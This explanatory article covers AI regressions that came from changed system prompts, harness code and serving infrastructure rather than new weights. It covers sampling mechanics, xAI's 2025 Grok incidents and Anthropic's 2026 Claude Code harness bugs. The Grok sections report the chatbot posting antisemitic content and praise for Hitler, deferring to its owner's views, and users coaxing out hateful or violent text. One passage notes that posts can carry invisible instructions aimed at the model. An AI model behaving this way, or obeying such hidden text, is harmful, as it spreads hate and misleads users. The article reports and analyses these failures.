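# AI model regressions caused by system prompts, serving software and infrastructure rather than by new weights

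## What stands between a model's weights and the answer a user sees?

A large language model's weights are a very long list of numbers set by training. They stay the same until someone retrains, edits or compresses the model. People who use ChatGPT, Claude or Grok interact with the weights through a served system, which consists of the model, the code that prepares its input, the machines that run it, the step that turns its scores into words, and the product code that handles the result.

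A regression is a change after which such a system performs or behaves worse than before. A new model is sometimes the cause, but in several well-documented cases the weights had not changed. New instructions altered the behaviour of xAI's Grok in 2025, and faults in the serving software spoiled answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT in February 2024 and from Anthropic's Claude in August and September 2025.

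Internal model diffing compares two models' weights or activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing an input) to find what changed inside. In these cases, a developer may correctly find no difference between the old model and the new one while users still get a worse product, because diffing covers only one part of the system. Which of these failures could diffing detect, what would detect the rest, and why did the providers' own tests miss them?

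One line of shorthand covers the path of a message through a served system:

answer = Sample(Run(weights, Assemble(message)))

The Assemble step turns the user's message into the full input for the model. The Run step applies the weights to that input and produces a score for every possible next token. A token is a word, part of a word, punctuation mark or other fragment that the model handles as a unit. The Sample step picks one token based on those scores. A weight update changes only the "weights" argument, and every other part can change while the weights stay the same.

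The shorthand doesn't show that Run and Sample alternate once per token, and it leaves out the product code that processes the finished text. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, gives nearly the same composition with a separate Parse step at the end. Hydari and Iqbal also point out that the output is a deterministic function of the weights, the input, the decoding procedure, the numerical environment and the state of the random number generator. So if a system's behaviour shifts and stays shifted, at least one of these has changed, but not necessarily the weights.

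### Assembling the context

The harness is the product code around a model that assembles its input, calls tools, stores history and sets options such as reasoning effort. Anything the model should take into account in a given call has to be in the context, the sequence of tokens it receives for that call.

The user's own words are often a small part of the text a model receives. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex builds its context. The context opens with a system message, a list of tools (including one that runs shell commands) and instructions specific to the model. The harness, which runs on the user's computer, then adds rules on file access and permissions, any further instructions from the developer or user, and the current folder. The user's message comes last. OpenAI's server supplies the system message and sets the order of the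 first three items, so a developer's prompt can change even if they freeze every file on their own side.

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before the user's message, and the model receives it as text, like the message itself. According to *System prompts*, a page in Anthropic's documentation, Claude's apps start every conversation with one, and Anthropic revises it periodically. These revisions don't apply to the API, which developers use to send requests from their own programs. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. The same weights can therefore run with several different prompts on the same day.

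The system prompt and the weights can also change at the same time. When Claude Opus 4.7 came out in April 2026, the software developer Willison (2026) compared its published system prompt with the one for Opus 4.6 and found several edits, including a new name for the developer platform and the addition of a browsing agent to the list of tools. A user who noticed a difference in the app that week could not easily tell whether the new weights or the new prompt had caused it.

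The software around a model also controls how much of the conversation history the model receives. Codex resends the earlier messages and tool results with each new turn, so the context grows towards the context window, the maximum number of tokens that a model can use in one call. Past a set threshold, Codex compacts the conversation by replacing the history with a shorter version, and the model can no longer see any details which that version leaves out. Even a plain API may remove material. For example, Anthropic's API drops the stored reasoning of Claude Fable 5.1 if a developer sends it to an earlier model. Many products also insert passages that a search step retrieves from documents or the web, so a change to the search step changes the context for an identical question.

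### Reaching a server

Large providers run many copies of a model, and a router (or load balancer) chooses which copy gets each request. In the August 2025 code of vLLM, an open-source serving engine, the router picks the server with the lowest score, which is four times the number of waiting requests plus the number of running ones (Gordic, *Inside vLLM*). It would choose a server with none waiting and sixteen running, which scores 16, over one with two waiting and ten running, which scores 18. *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) points out that routers use periodic snapshots of load, which may be out of date by the time the router acts. The same message sent twice in a row can easily go to different machines.

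This affects the user only if copies behave differently, and they can, because their configuration and even their hardware may differ. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) lists three kinds of chip that run Claude: Amazon's Trainium, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Anthropic aims for the same quality on all three, but each needs its own optimizations, so in practice there are at least three versions of Run for one set of weights. Anthropic's routing is also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tend to go to the server that took the first one. As a result, a faulty server may affect one person for a whole conversation and another person not at all.

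### Running the weights

The serving stack is the software and hardware that run the model for users. It passes the tokens of the context through the model's layers, which is called a forward pass. This produces a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The stack first processes the whole context, in pieces if it is long. After that, each pass needs to process only the newest token, because the stack keeps intermediate results for the earlier tokens in memory, in the key-value cache.

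The weights are constants in this calculation, but they do not determine how a machine carries it out. A kernel is a small program that performs one mathematical operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU or other AI chip. A batch is the group of requests that a server processes together in one forward pass, and its makeup changes from step to step as other people's requests come and go. Hydari and Iqbal explain that a change in batch size may lead the software to use a different kernel or add the same numbers in a different order, which shifts the logits slightly.

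Logits shift because computers round numbers. Numerical precision is the number of bits used to store each number, and fewer bits mean coarser rounding. In bf16, a common 16-bit format, values between 1 and 2 are about 0.008 apart. Logits of 1.350 and 1.354 both round to 1.3516, so two tokens with slightly different scores become tied.

Quantization means storing or computing a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory and time. A provider that quantizes the weights changes them without retraining, whereas one that quantizes only the activations or the cache leaves the weights as they were. Researchers differ on what counts as a model change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) includes both quantization and an edited system prompt. It classes new kernels, a different set of GPUs or a new version of CUDA (NVIDIA's software for running programs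 on its chips) as software and hardware changes. This classification suits the paper's aim of detecting any systematic change, whatever its source. For someone who wants to know what inspecting the inside of the model would reveal, an edited prompt belongs with Assemble.

### Picking a token

A function known as softmax converts the logits into probabilities. For a token i with logit z_i, at a temperature T:

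p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The exponentials make every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. The logarithms of these probabilities at T = 1 are the logprobs, which some APIs return along with the text.

Hydari and Iqbal use the example of a customer-support agent with four possible next tokens, whose logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. A real tokenizer would split these names into pieces, but treating each as one token simplifies the arithmetic. The temperature rows below give their figures, and the last two follow from their definitions of top-k and top-p.

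| Setting | lookup_order | escalate_case | ask_clarify | deny_request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |
| Temperature 1, top-k with k = 2 | 0.760 | 0.240 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 1, top-p with p = 0.9 | 0.649 | 0.206 | 0.145 | 0 |

Temperature controls how flat or peaked the distribution is. Raising it from 1 to 2 increases the chance that the agent denies the request from about one in fifty to about one in thirteen, with the same weights and logits. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software usually takes the most likely token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding.

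Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the probabilities of the rest to zero and rescales those that remain. Top-p keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example, the first two tokens total only 0.839, so a threshold of 0.9 also keeps the third. Anthropic typically uses a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999 for Claude, and at temperature 1 either value would keep all four. The aim is to exclude the many improbable tokens that make no sense in context.

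The sampler then draws a random number between 0 and 1 to choose among the options. At temperature 1, lookup_order covers the range from 0 to 0.637 and escalate_case covers 0.637 to 0.839, so a draw of 0.70 selects escalate_case. At temperature 0.5, the range for lookup_order extends past 0.70, so the same draw selects lookup_order.

The order of these operations also matters. Top-k keeps the same tokens at any temperature because scaling never changes their ranking, but top-p depends on their probabilities, which scaling does change. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) makes this point in general terms, and the example illustrates it. At temperature 0.5 and p = 0.9, if the software scales first, the top two tokens reach a combined probability of 0.956 and ask_clarify is dropped. If it truncates first, ask_clarify survives and is sampled about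 4% of the time. Two servers with identical weights and configuration files could differ in this way because somebody swapped two lines of code on one of them.

Some products further restrict the choice of token by requiring the output to follow a fixed format. vLLM can enforce the format by setting the logit of every token that would break it to minus infinity, so that softmax gives those tokens a probability of zero.

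### From tokens to an answer

The server appends the chosen token to the context and runs the model again, so one different token early on can change everything after it. The loop ends when the model produces a special end token, when the output reaches a length limit, or when the output contains a stop string, which is text the developer has chosen as a signal to finish. Gordic notes that vLLM cuts the output off at the stop string. A badly chosen stop string would therefore shorten answers even when the model works correctly.

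Product code then handles the model's output. In a chat app, it may do little more than filter and display the text. In an agent, the text may be a tool call, such as an instruction to run a search, edit a file or query a database. The harness parses the call, runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, so the whole process repeats with a longer input. Small differences in the output grow as this loop repeats. Hydari and Iqbal describe a database query that selects active accounts in one run and both active and pending accounts in another, a difference of a few tokens.

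The parsing code has its own rules for what counts as a valid call, how often to retry and how long to wait. If a developer tightens the validation rule, calls that used to go through start to fail. Users then see an agent that gives up halfway, although the model may have produced exactly the same tokens as the day before.

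## How did changed instructions alter Grok in 2025?

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. People can use it in its own app or tag @grok in a post on Musk's social network X to get a public reply. In February, May and July 2025, its answers changed abruptly, and each time xAI blamed altered instructions rather than a new model. xAI therefore placed all three faults in what the previous section calls the Assemble step.

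### How an instruction reaches every word of an answer

A system prompt has a wide effect because the model computes each token of its answer from all the text before it. Let s stand for the system prompt, x for the user's message and y_1, y_2 and so on for the tokens of the answer. At temperature 1, with no truncation, the probability of a whole answer is:

P(answer | s, x) = ∏_t P(y_t | s, x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

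The prompt s appears in every factor of this product. Inside the model, attention layers let each position use the activations at earlier positions, including those of the prompt. The weights stay fixed and determine how the model responds to any given prompt, so a new prompt can bring out a response that training made possible but that users had rarely seen.

A small shift in a token's score can change its probability substantially. If a token has a probability of 1% and a new instruction raises its logit by 3 without affecting the others, its odds grow by a factor of about 20 (e³) and its probability rises to about 17%.

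Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, measured this effect on Grok 4. They took the system prompt that xAI had published and wrote a second version with a conservative Christian slant. They asked the model the same open-ended questions under each prompt and used a statistical test to compare the average meaning of the two sets of answers. The test found a difference in all 37 comparisons where the prompts differed and in none of the 13 where they were the same. However, the test is very sensitive, and earlier work with the same method found that even typing errors in a prompt could produce a detectable shift. The result shows that changing the prompt changed the answers, but not how large or harmful the change was.

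In 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About White Genocide*, Georgia Tech computer scientist Mark Riedl said that models can react unpredictably to hidden instructions, especially when these conflict with other instructions from the platform or the user. Instructions can also affect more than the opinions a model expresses. For example, an instruction about the length of answers contributed to the decline of Claude Code in 2026.

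### February: an instruction about sources

The first incident came about a week after xAI released Grok 3. xAI let users read Grok's prompts, and several people on X noticed a new line telling the model to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the line was real. He said that a former OpenAI employee at xAI had added it without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI removed it as soon as people pointed it out. He didn't say how long it had been live.

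The line instructed Grok to disregard certain sources in its answers but left the model's training unchanged. When Fortune asked Grok about Musk for Nolan's article, it answered that he does amplify disinformation. This is consistent with the effect ending when the instruction was removed.

The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* found that both Grok 2 and Grok 3 avoided naming Musk on this subject, even after the reporter rephrased the question. Because the two models have different weights, a shared instruction would explain the common shift more simply than two rounds of retraining, though the pattern alone can't prove it.

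### May: an "unauthorized modification"

On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim about the country's white minority, in replies to unrelated posts. X users noticed at once, and the replies stopped within hours. According to the company statement reported in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, someone had changed the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time that day. xAI called the change an unauthorized modification, and *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* adds that the employee responsible had bypassed the company's code review.

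xAI didn't name the employee or release the altered text. Grok itself, when users asked, produced a supposed instruction to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real, but a chatbot's account of its own prompt is poor evidence because models invent such details easily. Kröger and Barkett wanted to use the May prompt in their experiments and could not, because xAI never published it.

The explanation for the May incident rests mainly on xAI's own account, but it also fits how the incident unfolded. One subject suddenly appeared in answers to unrelated questions and was gone by the next day. An added instruction would have this effect. Changed weights could too, but xAI would have had to deploy a new version of the model and withdraw it within a day.

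### July: old instructions come back

The July incident is the best documented of the three and the most disputed. Musk had complained about Grok's politics for several weeks beforehand. In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States was more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. On July 4, he announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference.

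Over that weekend xAI edited the bot's published prompt. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) quotes two of the new instructions: to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased, and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. By the morning of July 8, users were accusing Grok of a tilt to the right. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes an answer that called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

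According to xAI, the decisive change came between those two moments, at about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, when it updated "an upstream code path" for @grok, meaning code that runs before the text reaches the model. xAI said the update unintentionally appended a set of instructions that it had retired. The company gave this account in a long thread on X, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length and *Groks instructies*, an unofficial web page, reproduces in full. The company didn't say in the thread who wrote the update.

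During the night and the following day, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" after a video-game character, and posted antisemitic stereotypes. Some users got it to write violent rape narratives. xAI noticed the replies on the morning of July 8 and disabled the bot at about 3:13 PM, a little over 16 hours after the update.

The appended text ran to about a dozen instructions. Many of them look harmless, such as replying in the language of the post, leaving out links and not promising to take actions for a user. Others called for a "maximally based and truth seeking AI" ("based" is internet slang for boldly indifferent to what others think) and for scepticism towards mainstream authority and media. To find the lines that mattered, xAI ran ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see whether the fault goes away. It named three:

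- Grok should speak bluntly and not worry about offending the politically correct.
- It should pick up a post's tone, context and language and mirror them in its answer.
- It should answer as a person would and hold the reader's interest, without repeating what the post already contains.

The effect of the second and third lines depends heavily on what else is in the context. When someone tags @grok, the model receives the post along with earlier posts in the thread. An instruction to reflect the tone of a post leads to a friendly reply when the post is about gardening, but it can lead to more hate speech in a thread already full of it. Grok's reply then becomes part of the thread, making the context even worse for the next user's question. xAI similarly said the lines led Grok to reinforce leanings that users had already triggered, including hate speech in the same thread, and to prioritize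 an engaging reply over its "core values".

### Grok 4 and the searches for Musk's opinions

xAI launched Grok 4 the day after it disabled the bot, and users soon found two more problems. Asked for its surname, the model had none to give, so it searched the web and came back with "MechaHitler", by then a widely shared meme. Deleting the old instructions had not deleted the posts and jokes about the July incident, and a search could bring them back into the context.

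The other problem was that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that several users, including Willison, saw this happen. In one test, a user asked Grok 4 to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. It searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and cited his stance in its reasoning. Asking "Who should one" support instead of "Who do you" produced a longer answer with a range of sources. The news agency AFP found in its own tests that Grok referred to Musk only for certain questions.

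The published prompt did not instruct Grok 4 to look up Musk's views. According to The Decoder, Willison's explanation is that the model has learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, so it uses his views as a guide to its own. On July 15, xAI said it had "tweaked the prompts" to deal with both problems. The new text, which Willison (2025) found in the public repository, required Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It also instructed Grok to treat the web as unreliable and avoid searching it for questions about its own identity.

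In this case, xAI used an instruction to suppress a behaviour that it had never instructed Grok to show. A comment in the prompt read "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". xAI was therefore treating this failure as a fault in the model that a prompt could temporarily cover up, only days after it had declared another failure independent of the model.

### Was the July failure independent of the model?

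xAI's thread called the faulty update "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok". This could mean that the update left the model alone, or it could mean that the model had no part in what happened. There is decent evidence for the narrower claim and very little for the broader one.

The timing supports the narrower claim, since the worst replies fell within the 16-hour period xAI gave. xAI also said that no other service running on a Grok model was affected. *No Grok No*, a critical LessWrong forum post from the day after the incident, noted that by all reports the private Grok had kept working normally while the public account went wrong. If both ran on the same weights, the difference must have come from what surrounded the model, but the thread doesn't state which model each service was using.

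xAI's ablations are the most direct evidence. They kept the model fixed and varied the instructions, which is the right way to find out which lines mattered. But the company published no counts, and an experiment on a single model can't measure how much that model contributed.

Critics' first reason to doubt the account was Musk's announcement of July 4, which shows that xAI had changed something before the faulty update, but not what. *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* reports that Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suspected that @grok was already running an early version of Grok 4 and that a repair would probably require retraining. Others suspected fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. If either suspicion is right, new weights had made the bot more fragile before the old instructions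 took effect. But the announcement fits an edited prompt just as well, and that is the change that people could see.

That edit complicates xAI's story in another way, because the published line on politically incorrect claims overlapped with the deprecated instructions. The line was live before 11 PM on July 7, and xAI removed it on July 8, the same day it disabled the bot, so the end of the outbreak doesn't show which set of instructions was responsible. *No Grok No* quotes an observer who pointed out that the weekend's edit had also removed warnings to be careful with X posts and search results. It also reproduces an exchange in which Grok blamed Jewish studio executives for subversive themes in Hollywood, and places it before the "MechaHitler" posts. If this exchange took place before 11 PM on July 7, the deprecated instructions can't have caused it.

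However, the published line alone was probably not enough to cause the outbreak. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reported that xAI restored the line on July 15. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* reported that it was in Grok 4's prompt at about the same time. Neither article reports a second wave of praise for Hitler.

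Another objection to Musk's explanation is that Grok sometimes made antisemitic remarks unprompted. Musk wrote on July 9 that the bot had been "too compliant to user prompts", and PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler* quotes him later blaming "a system prompt regression" that let people manipulate it. Many of the worst exchanges fit this account. The best-known answer about Hitler came after a user asked which 20th-century historical figure could best deal with a supposed problem. But Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting. In one case described by the news site Maginative, a user only asked Grok to identify a person in a screenshot, and Grok added a remark about her Jewish-sounding surname.

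If nothing in the thread pointed that way, mirroring the thread is not a complete explanation. The content had to come from somewhere else, such as the model's training, material found by a search, or the other appended lines. Another possible source is hidden text in the post itself. *No Grok No* warns that posts to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so single examples are hard to interpret because a screenshot may not show everything the model received.

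On July 12, the day xAI's thread appeared, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The foundation model is the large model that a company trains on broad data before adapting it to a product. Taken literally, Musk's post contradicts the idea that the model had no part in the failure. It doesn't contradict the narrower claim about what xAI changed on July 7, because Musk was describing how hard it was to steer Grok between two political extremes.

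Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, similarly told NPR that language models start from unfiltered online text, and that the changes to Grok seem to have made it more likely to reproduce the toxic parts of that text. PolitiFact also attributed the repeated incidents to both the training material and the instructions.

A prompt and a model can easily be joint causes of a reply. Suppose two models differ in how likely they are to give a certain kind of hateful reply, and the same instruction adds 4 to the log-odds of that reply in each. The numbers below are invented, but the calculation uses the logistic function, which is softmax with two options.

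| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, log-odds of −9 | 0.01% | 0.7% |
| Model B, log-odds of −5 | 0.7% | 27% |

A company that runs only Model B will see hateful replies rise from less than 1% to more than 25% when the instruction is added, and fall again when it is removed. Its engineers will correctly conclude that the instruction caused the rise. Someone who tries the same instruction on Model A will find it nearly harmless, and will also be right to say that it can't turn a decent model into a Nazi.

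*No Grok No* makes the second argument about the real case. It claims with great confidence that adding the published line to the prompts of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything like the July posts. This may well be true, but it's a judgement from experience, not a test result. To settle the matter, someone would need to run xAI's appended instructions and the original threads through several models, with and without the three lines that xAI named. Comparing @grok's weights from before and after July 7 could show whether xAI had changed the model, but an unchanged model could still have contributed to the outcome.

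The New York Times came closest to such an experiment. According to The Decoder, reporters used Grok's API to ask the model 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under system prompts that xAI had used at different times. Under the prompt of May 16, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the prompt of July 6, it associated the left with more violent incidents. By July 11, the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions. *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*, heise online's report on the same analysis, adds that the first update after the July outbreak moved the answers clearly to the left, and that xAI reversed this within days.

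If the API served the same model throughout, only the instructions varied, so this is good evidence that instructions alone can change the political slant of Grok's answers. In the same experiment, however, Grok's answers on social topics such as abortion and discrimination leaned left under every prompt, presumably because its training had a stronger effect than the prompts. A version for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions gave more neutral answers overall, close to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. These tests do not reproduce the July outbreak, because they used a list of survey questions rather than the hostile threads in which the three prompt lines blamed for the outbreak took effect.

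A smaller test by CNN bears on how much the model itself contributed. Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt 'White Nationalist Tone' During Experiment* reports that Grok 4 answered a request for that tone with a string of antisemitic conspiracy claims. CNN repeated the request several times over several days, and by the Sunday the model no longer responded in the same way. The claims were not spontaneous, since the correspondent had asked for the tone, but the test shows that a short user request could get this material out of Grok after xAI had deleted the old instructions.

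On this evidence, xAI was probably right that the July 7 update changed the instructions and not the weights. Calling the update "independent" of the model is too strong, though, if that also covers Grok's resulting behavior. Calling the instructions "deprecated" explains how they returned but not why they existed. xAI must have written or approved them at some point, and Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's AI Was Ordered to Be Edgy. It Became a Monster* argues that they fit the way the company had marketed Grok from the start.

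### Did publishing the prompts help?

After the May incident, xAI promised to review prompt changes more strictly, monitor more closely and publish Grok's system prompts. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reports that the company would put them on GitHub, a site for sharing code, from then on. Of the major AI companies checked for the article, only xAI and Anthropic published their system prompts. xAI keeps the prompts for both the chat assistant and the @grok bot in a repository called grok-prompts.

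Public access to Grok's instructions worked well in February, when users read the offending line and xAI withdrew it. It worked only partly in July. People could see the weekend's instruction on politically incorrect claims, and journalists reported it within days. But in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison reported that he could not find the line about not being afraid to offend the politically correct in the repository's history. xAI updated the repository by hand, so the published prompt could differ from the one in use. Willison recommended that the repository update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt.

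Even this might have missed the July fault. By xAI's account, a piece of code appended the old instructions to the bot's input, so a repository that matched the official prompt file could still have looked normal. To catch such an error, a company has to record the complete context that the model receives. There were other gaps too. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes how Grok's own website revealed the instructions for a range of characters, including a therapist and a conspiracy theorist whose job was to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world.

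The promise of stricter review had a similar weakness. It addressed the cause of the May incident, an employee editing the prompt without permission, but the July change came in through a software update. xAI said in its thread that it tests changes to @grok, including its special prompt and tools, against a range of simulated X users before release. Either the July 7 update bypassed these tests or the tests failed to catch the problem. Monitoring detected the replies on the morning of July 8, but the bot kept posting until mid-afternoon.

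After Grok's bad replies in July, xAI deleted the appended instructions, replayed the posts and threads that had triggered those replies, and checked that the new system handled them properly. It also announced additional "observability systems" (tools that let engineers see what a running system is doing) and new checks before release. These measures suit the fault much better than publishing the prompts does, because a replay tests the whole path from a post on X to the reply. xAI gave no results that would let outsiders judge how well the measures work.

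A later incident involved code rather than prompts. Users discovered that xAI's command-line tool for programmers could upload the entire folder they ran it in to the company's storage, and one person reported that it had uploaded their passwords and private keys. The company again responded by publishing material, this time the tool's source code, as Willison reports in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*. He had seen no official explanation of why the tool uploaded the files. Nobody could have found the problem in a public archive of system prompts, because the uploading happened in the product code around the model.

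## How did Claude Code get worse while the model and its API stayed the same?

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses Claude to read and edit a project's files and run tests. In spring 2026, many programmers complained that it had gotten worse. Fortune (2026) reported in mid-April that heavy users found the model increasingly ignored instructions, took inappropriate shortcuts and made more mistakes in complex work. On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the harness. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents) and the agent Claude Cowork.

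Anthropic also said that its API was unaffected. Claude Code gets its answers from Claude through that API, but the changes were all in the requests that the harness sent. The harness first requested less reasoning, then discarded reasoning from the conversation history, and finally added a rule about length to the system prompt. A developer who wrote their own requests would have noticed no change, and a monitor that sent test questions straight to the API would not have detected one.

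### A lower default for reasoning effort

Claude can generate reasoning, or "thinking", before it answers. It produces this reasoning one token at a time, so more thinking means a longer wait. At a hypothetical 50 tokens per second, 6,000 thinking tokens delay the answer by two minutes and 1,500 by half a minute. Thinking also counts against a subscriber's usage allowance.

Developers control this tradeoff with the effort parameter, which has levels from low to max. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, the setting is a signal, not a strict budget. At medium effort, Claude still thinks about hard problems, but less than at high effort, and it may skip thinking on simple ones. The setting also affects the rest of the response, and at lower levels Claude tends to make fewer tool calls and go straight to action. Many of a coding agent's tool calls read files, so at lower effort the agent can end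 up editing code after reading less of it.

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, it set the default effort level to high. Some users found that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks, and on March 4 the company made it the default. In the release note, which NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68* reproduces, Anthropic told Max and Team subscribers that medium was "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness". It also explained the change in a dialog in the program.

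Anthropic lowered the default effort deliberately, and the code worked as intended. The change was still a regression for anyone whose work needed longer reasoning, and Anthropic now calls it "the wrong tradeoff". Users could switch back with one command, but most kept the default even after Anthropic added a startup notice and a more visible effort selector. Fortune attributed the change to saving tokens, while Anthropic's account stresses waiting times and usage limits. Lower effort helps with all three, so the main reason can't be inferred from the change alone.

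Anthropic says it reversed the decision on April 7, but Pro and Max subscribers, who pay for individual plans, waited about two weeks longer. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) records the return to high effort on April 7 for Team and Enterprise customers and for people who use an API key or a cloud platform. Pro and Max subscribers got it back on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in the week of April 20, according to Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026). The blogger arknill, who checked the postmortem against the changelog, dates this release to April 21. The lower default therefore lasted 48 days for these subscribers instead of 34.

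Medium effort can be a reasonable default. Anthropic's documentation recommends it for most uses of Sonnet 4.6, including coding agents, and its *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* gives it as the default for that model, released in September 2026. "Medium" doesn't mean a fixed amount of reasoning, since Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same setting. Opus 5 defaulted to high, so a developer who switches to Opus 5.5 without setting the effort level gets new weights and a lower setting at the same time, and will struggle to tell which caused any difference.

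### Reasoning that disappeared after a break

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so on later turns the model can use its earlier edits and tool calls along with the reasons for them.

Resending a long history would be slow and expensive without a prompt cache, which stores the results of processing the context so the next request can reuse them. The server discards them after a period of inactivity. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team said that, in an extreme case, a user with 900,000 tokens of context who returns after an hour may use up a significant part of their limit with a single message.

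On March 26, Anthropic released code to make returning to an idle session cheaper. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the harness was supposed to leave out old reasoning once and then go back to sending the full reasoning history. Because of a bug, after one such break, every later request from that process had the API keep only the most recent block of reasoning.

Suppose a programmer comes back from lunch and sends four more messages, and the model produces one block of reasoning in reply to each, labeled R1 to R4. The table shows which blocks the model would have had in its context at each turn.

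| Turn after the break | As designed | With the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none yet | none yet |
| 2 | R1 | R1 |
| 3 | R1, R2 | R2 |
| 4 | R1, R2, R3 | R3 |

If R1 contained the reason for leaving a shared function alone, that reason was gone by turn 3. The earlier edits and tool results were still in the history, so the model had a record of what it had done but not of why. In this example the loss starts two turns after the break, so the user would have found it hard to connect the loss to the break.

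The model could also lose its reasoning in the middle of a task. Anthropic explains that a message sent during a tool call started a new turn under the faulty setting, so the API dropped even the reasoning behind that call. If a programmer sent a message while the model was running a test, for example, the result arrived in a context that no longer contained the model's reasoning about why the test might be failing. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The bug affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 until April 10, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

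The same bug used up people's allowances. A cache can only reuse the part of a request that matches an earlier one from the beginning. In a normal session, each request repeats the previous one and adds to the end, so nearly everything matches. In SyFI's public collection of 8,058 Claude Code and Codex sessions, about 96% of the input tokens came from the cache. The bug removed an older block of reasoning on every turn. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, this invalidates the cache from where the block used to be, so the server has to process the rest of the request again.

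For Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $4 per million new input tokens and $0.20 per million tokens from the cache. If 100,000 tokens follow the missing block, processing them costs $0.40 instead of $0.02. Subscribers don't pay by the token, but they have usage limits. Anthropic believes these cache misses explain the separate complaints about limits running out too quickly, though it published no figures.

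Anthropic described the bug as a corner case that affected only stale sessions, but how rare those sessions are depends on how people work. In his blog post *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) counted 11 sessions that he had left open for later, and estimated that he spent more time in such stale sessions than in new ones.

### A length limit in the system prompt

Opus 4.7 came out on April 16. It writes more than its predecessor, which helps on hard problems but uses more tokens. Anthropic tried to make it write less through training, changes to the product and a new line in Claude Code's system prompt. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task required more detail.

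Anthropic had tested the line for several weeks without seeing a regression. When it investigated the complaints, it used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt one at a time to measure their effects, as xAI had done with Grok's instructions. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the line included, and Anthropic removed it on April 20. Sonnet 4.6 had received the same instruction, but Anthropic gave no figure for it.

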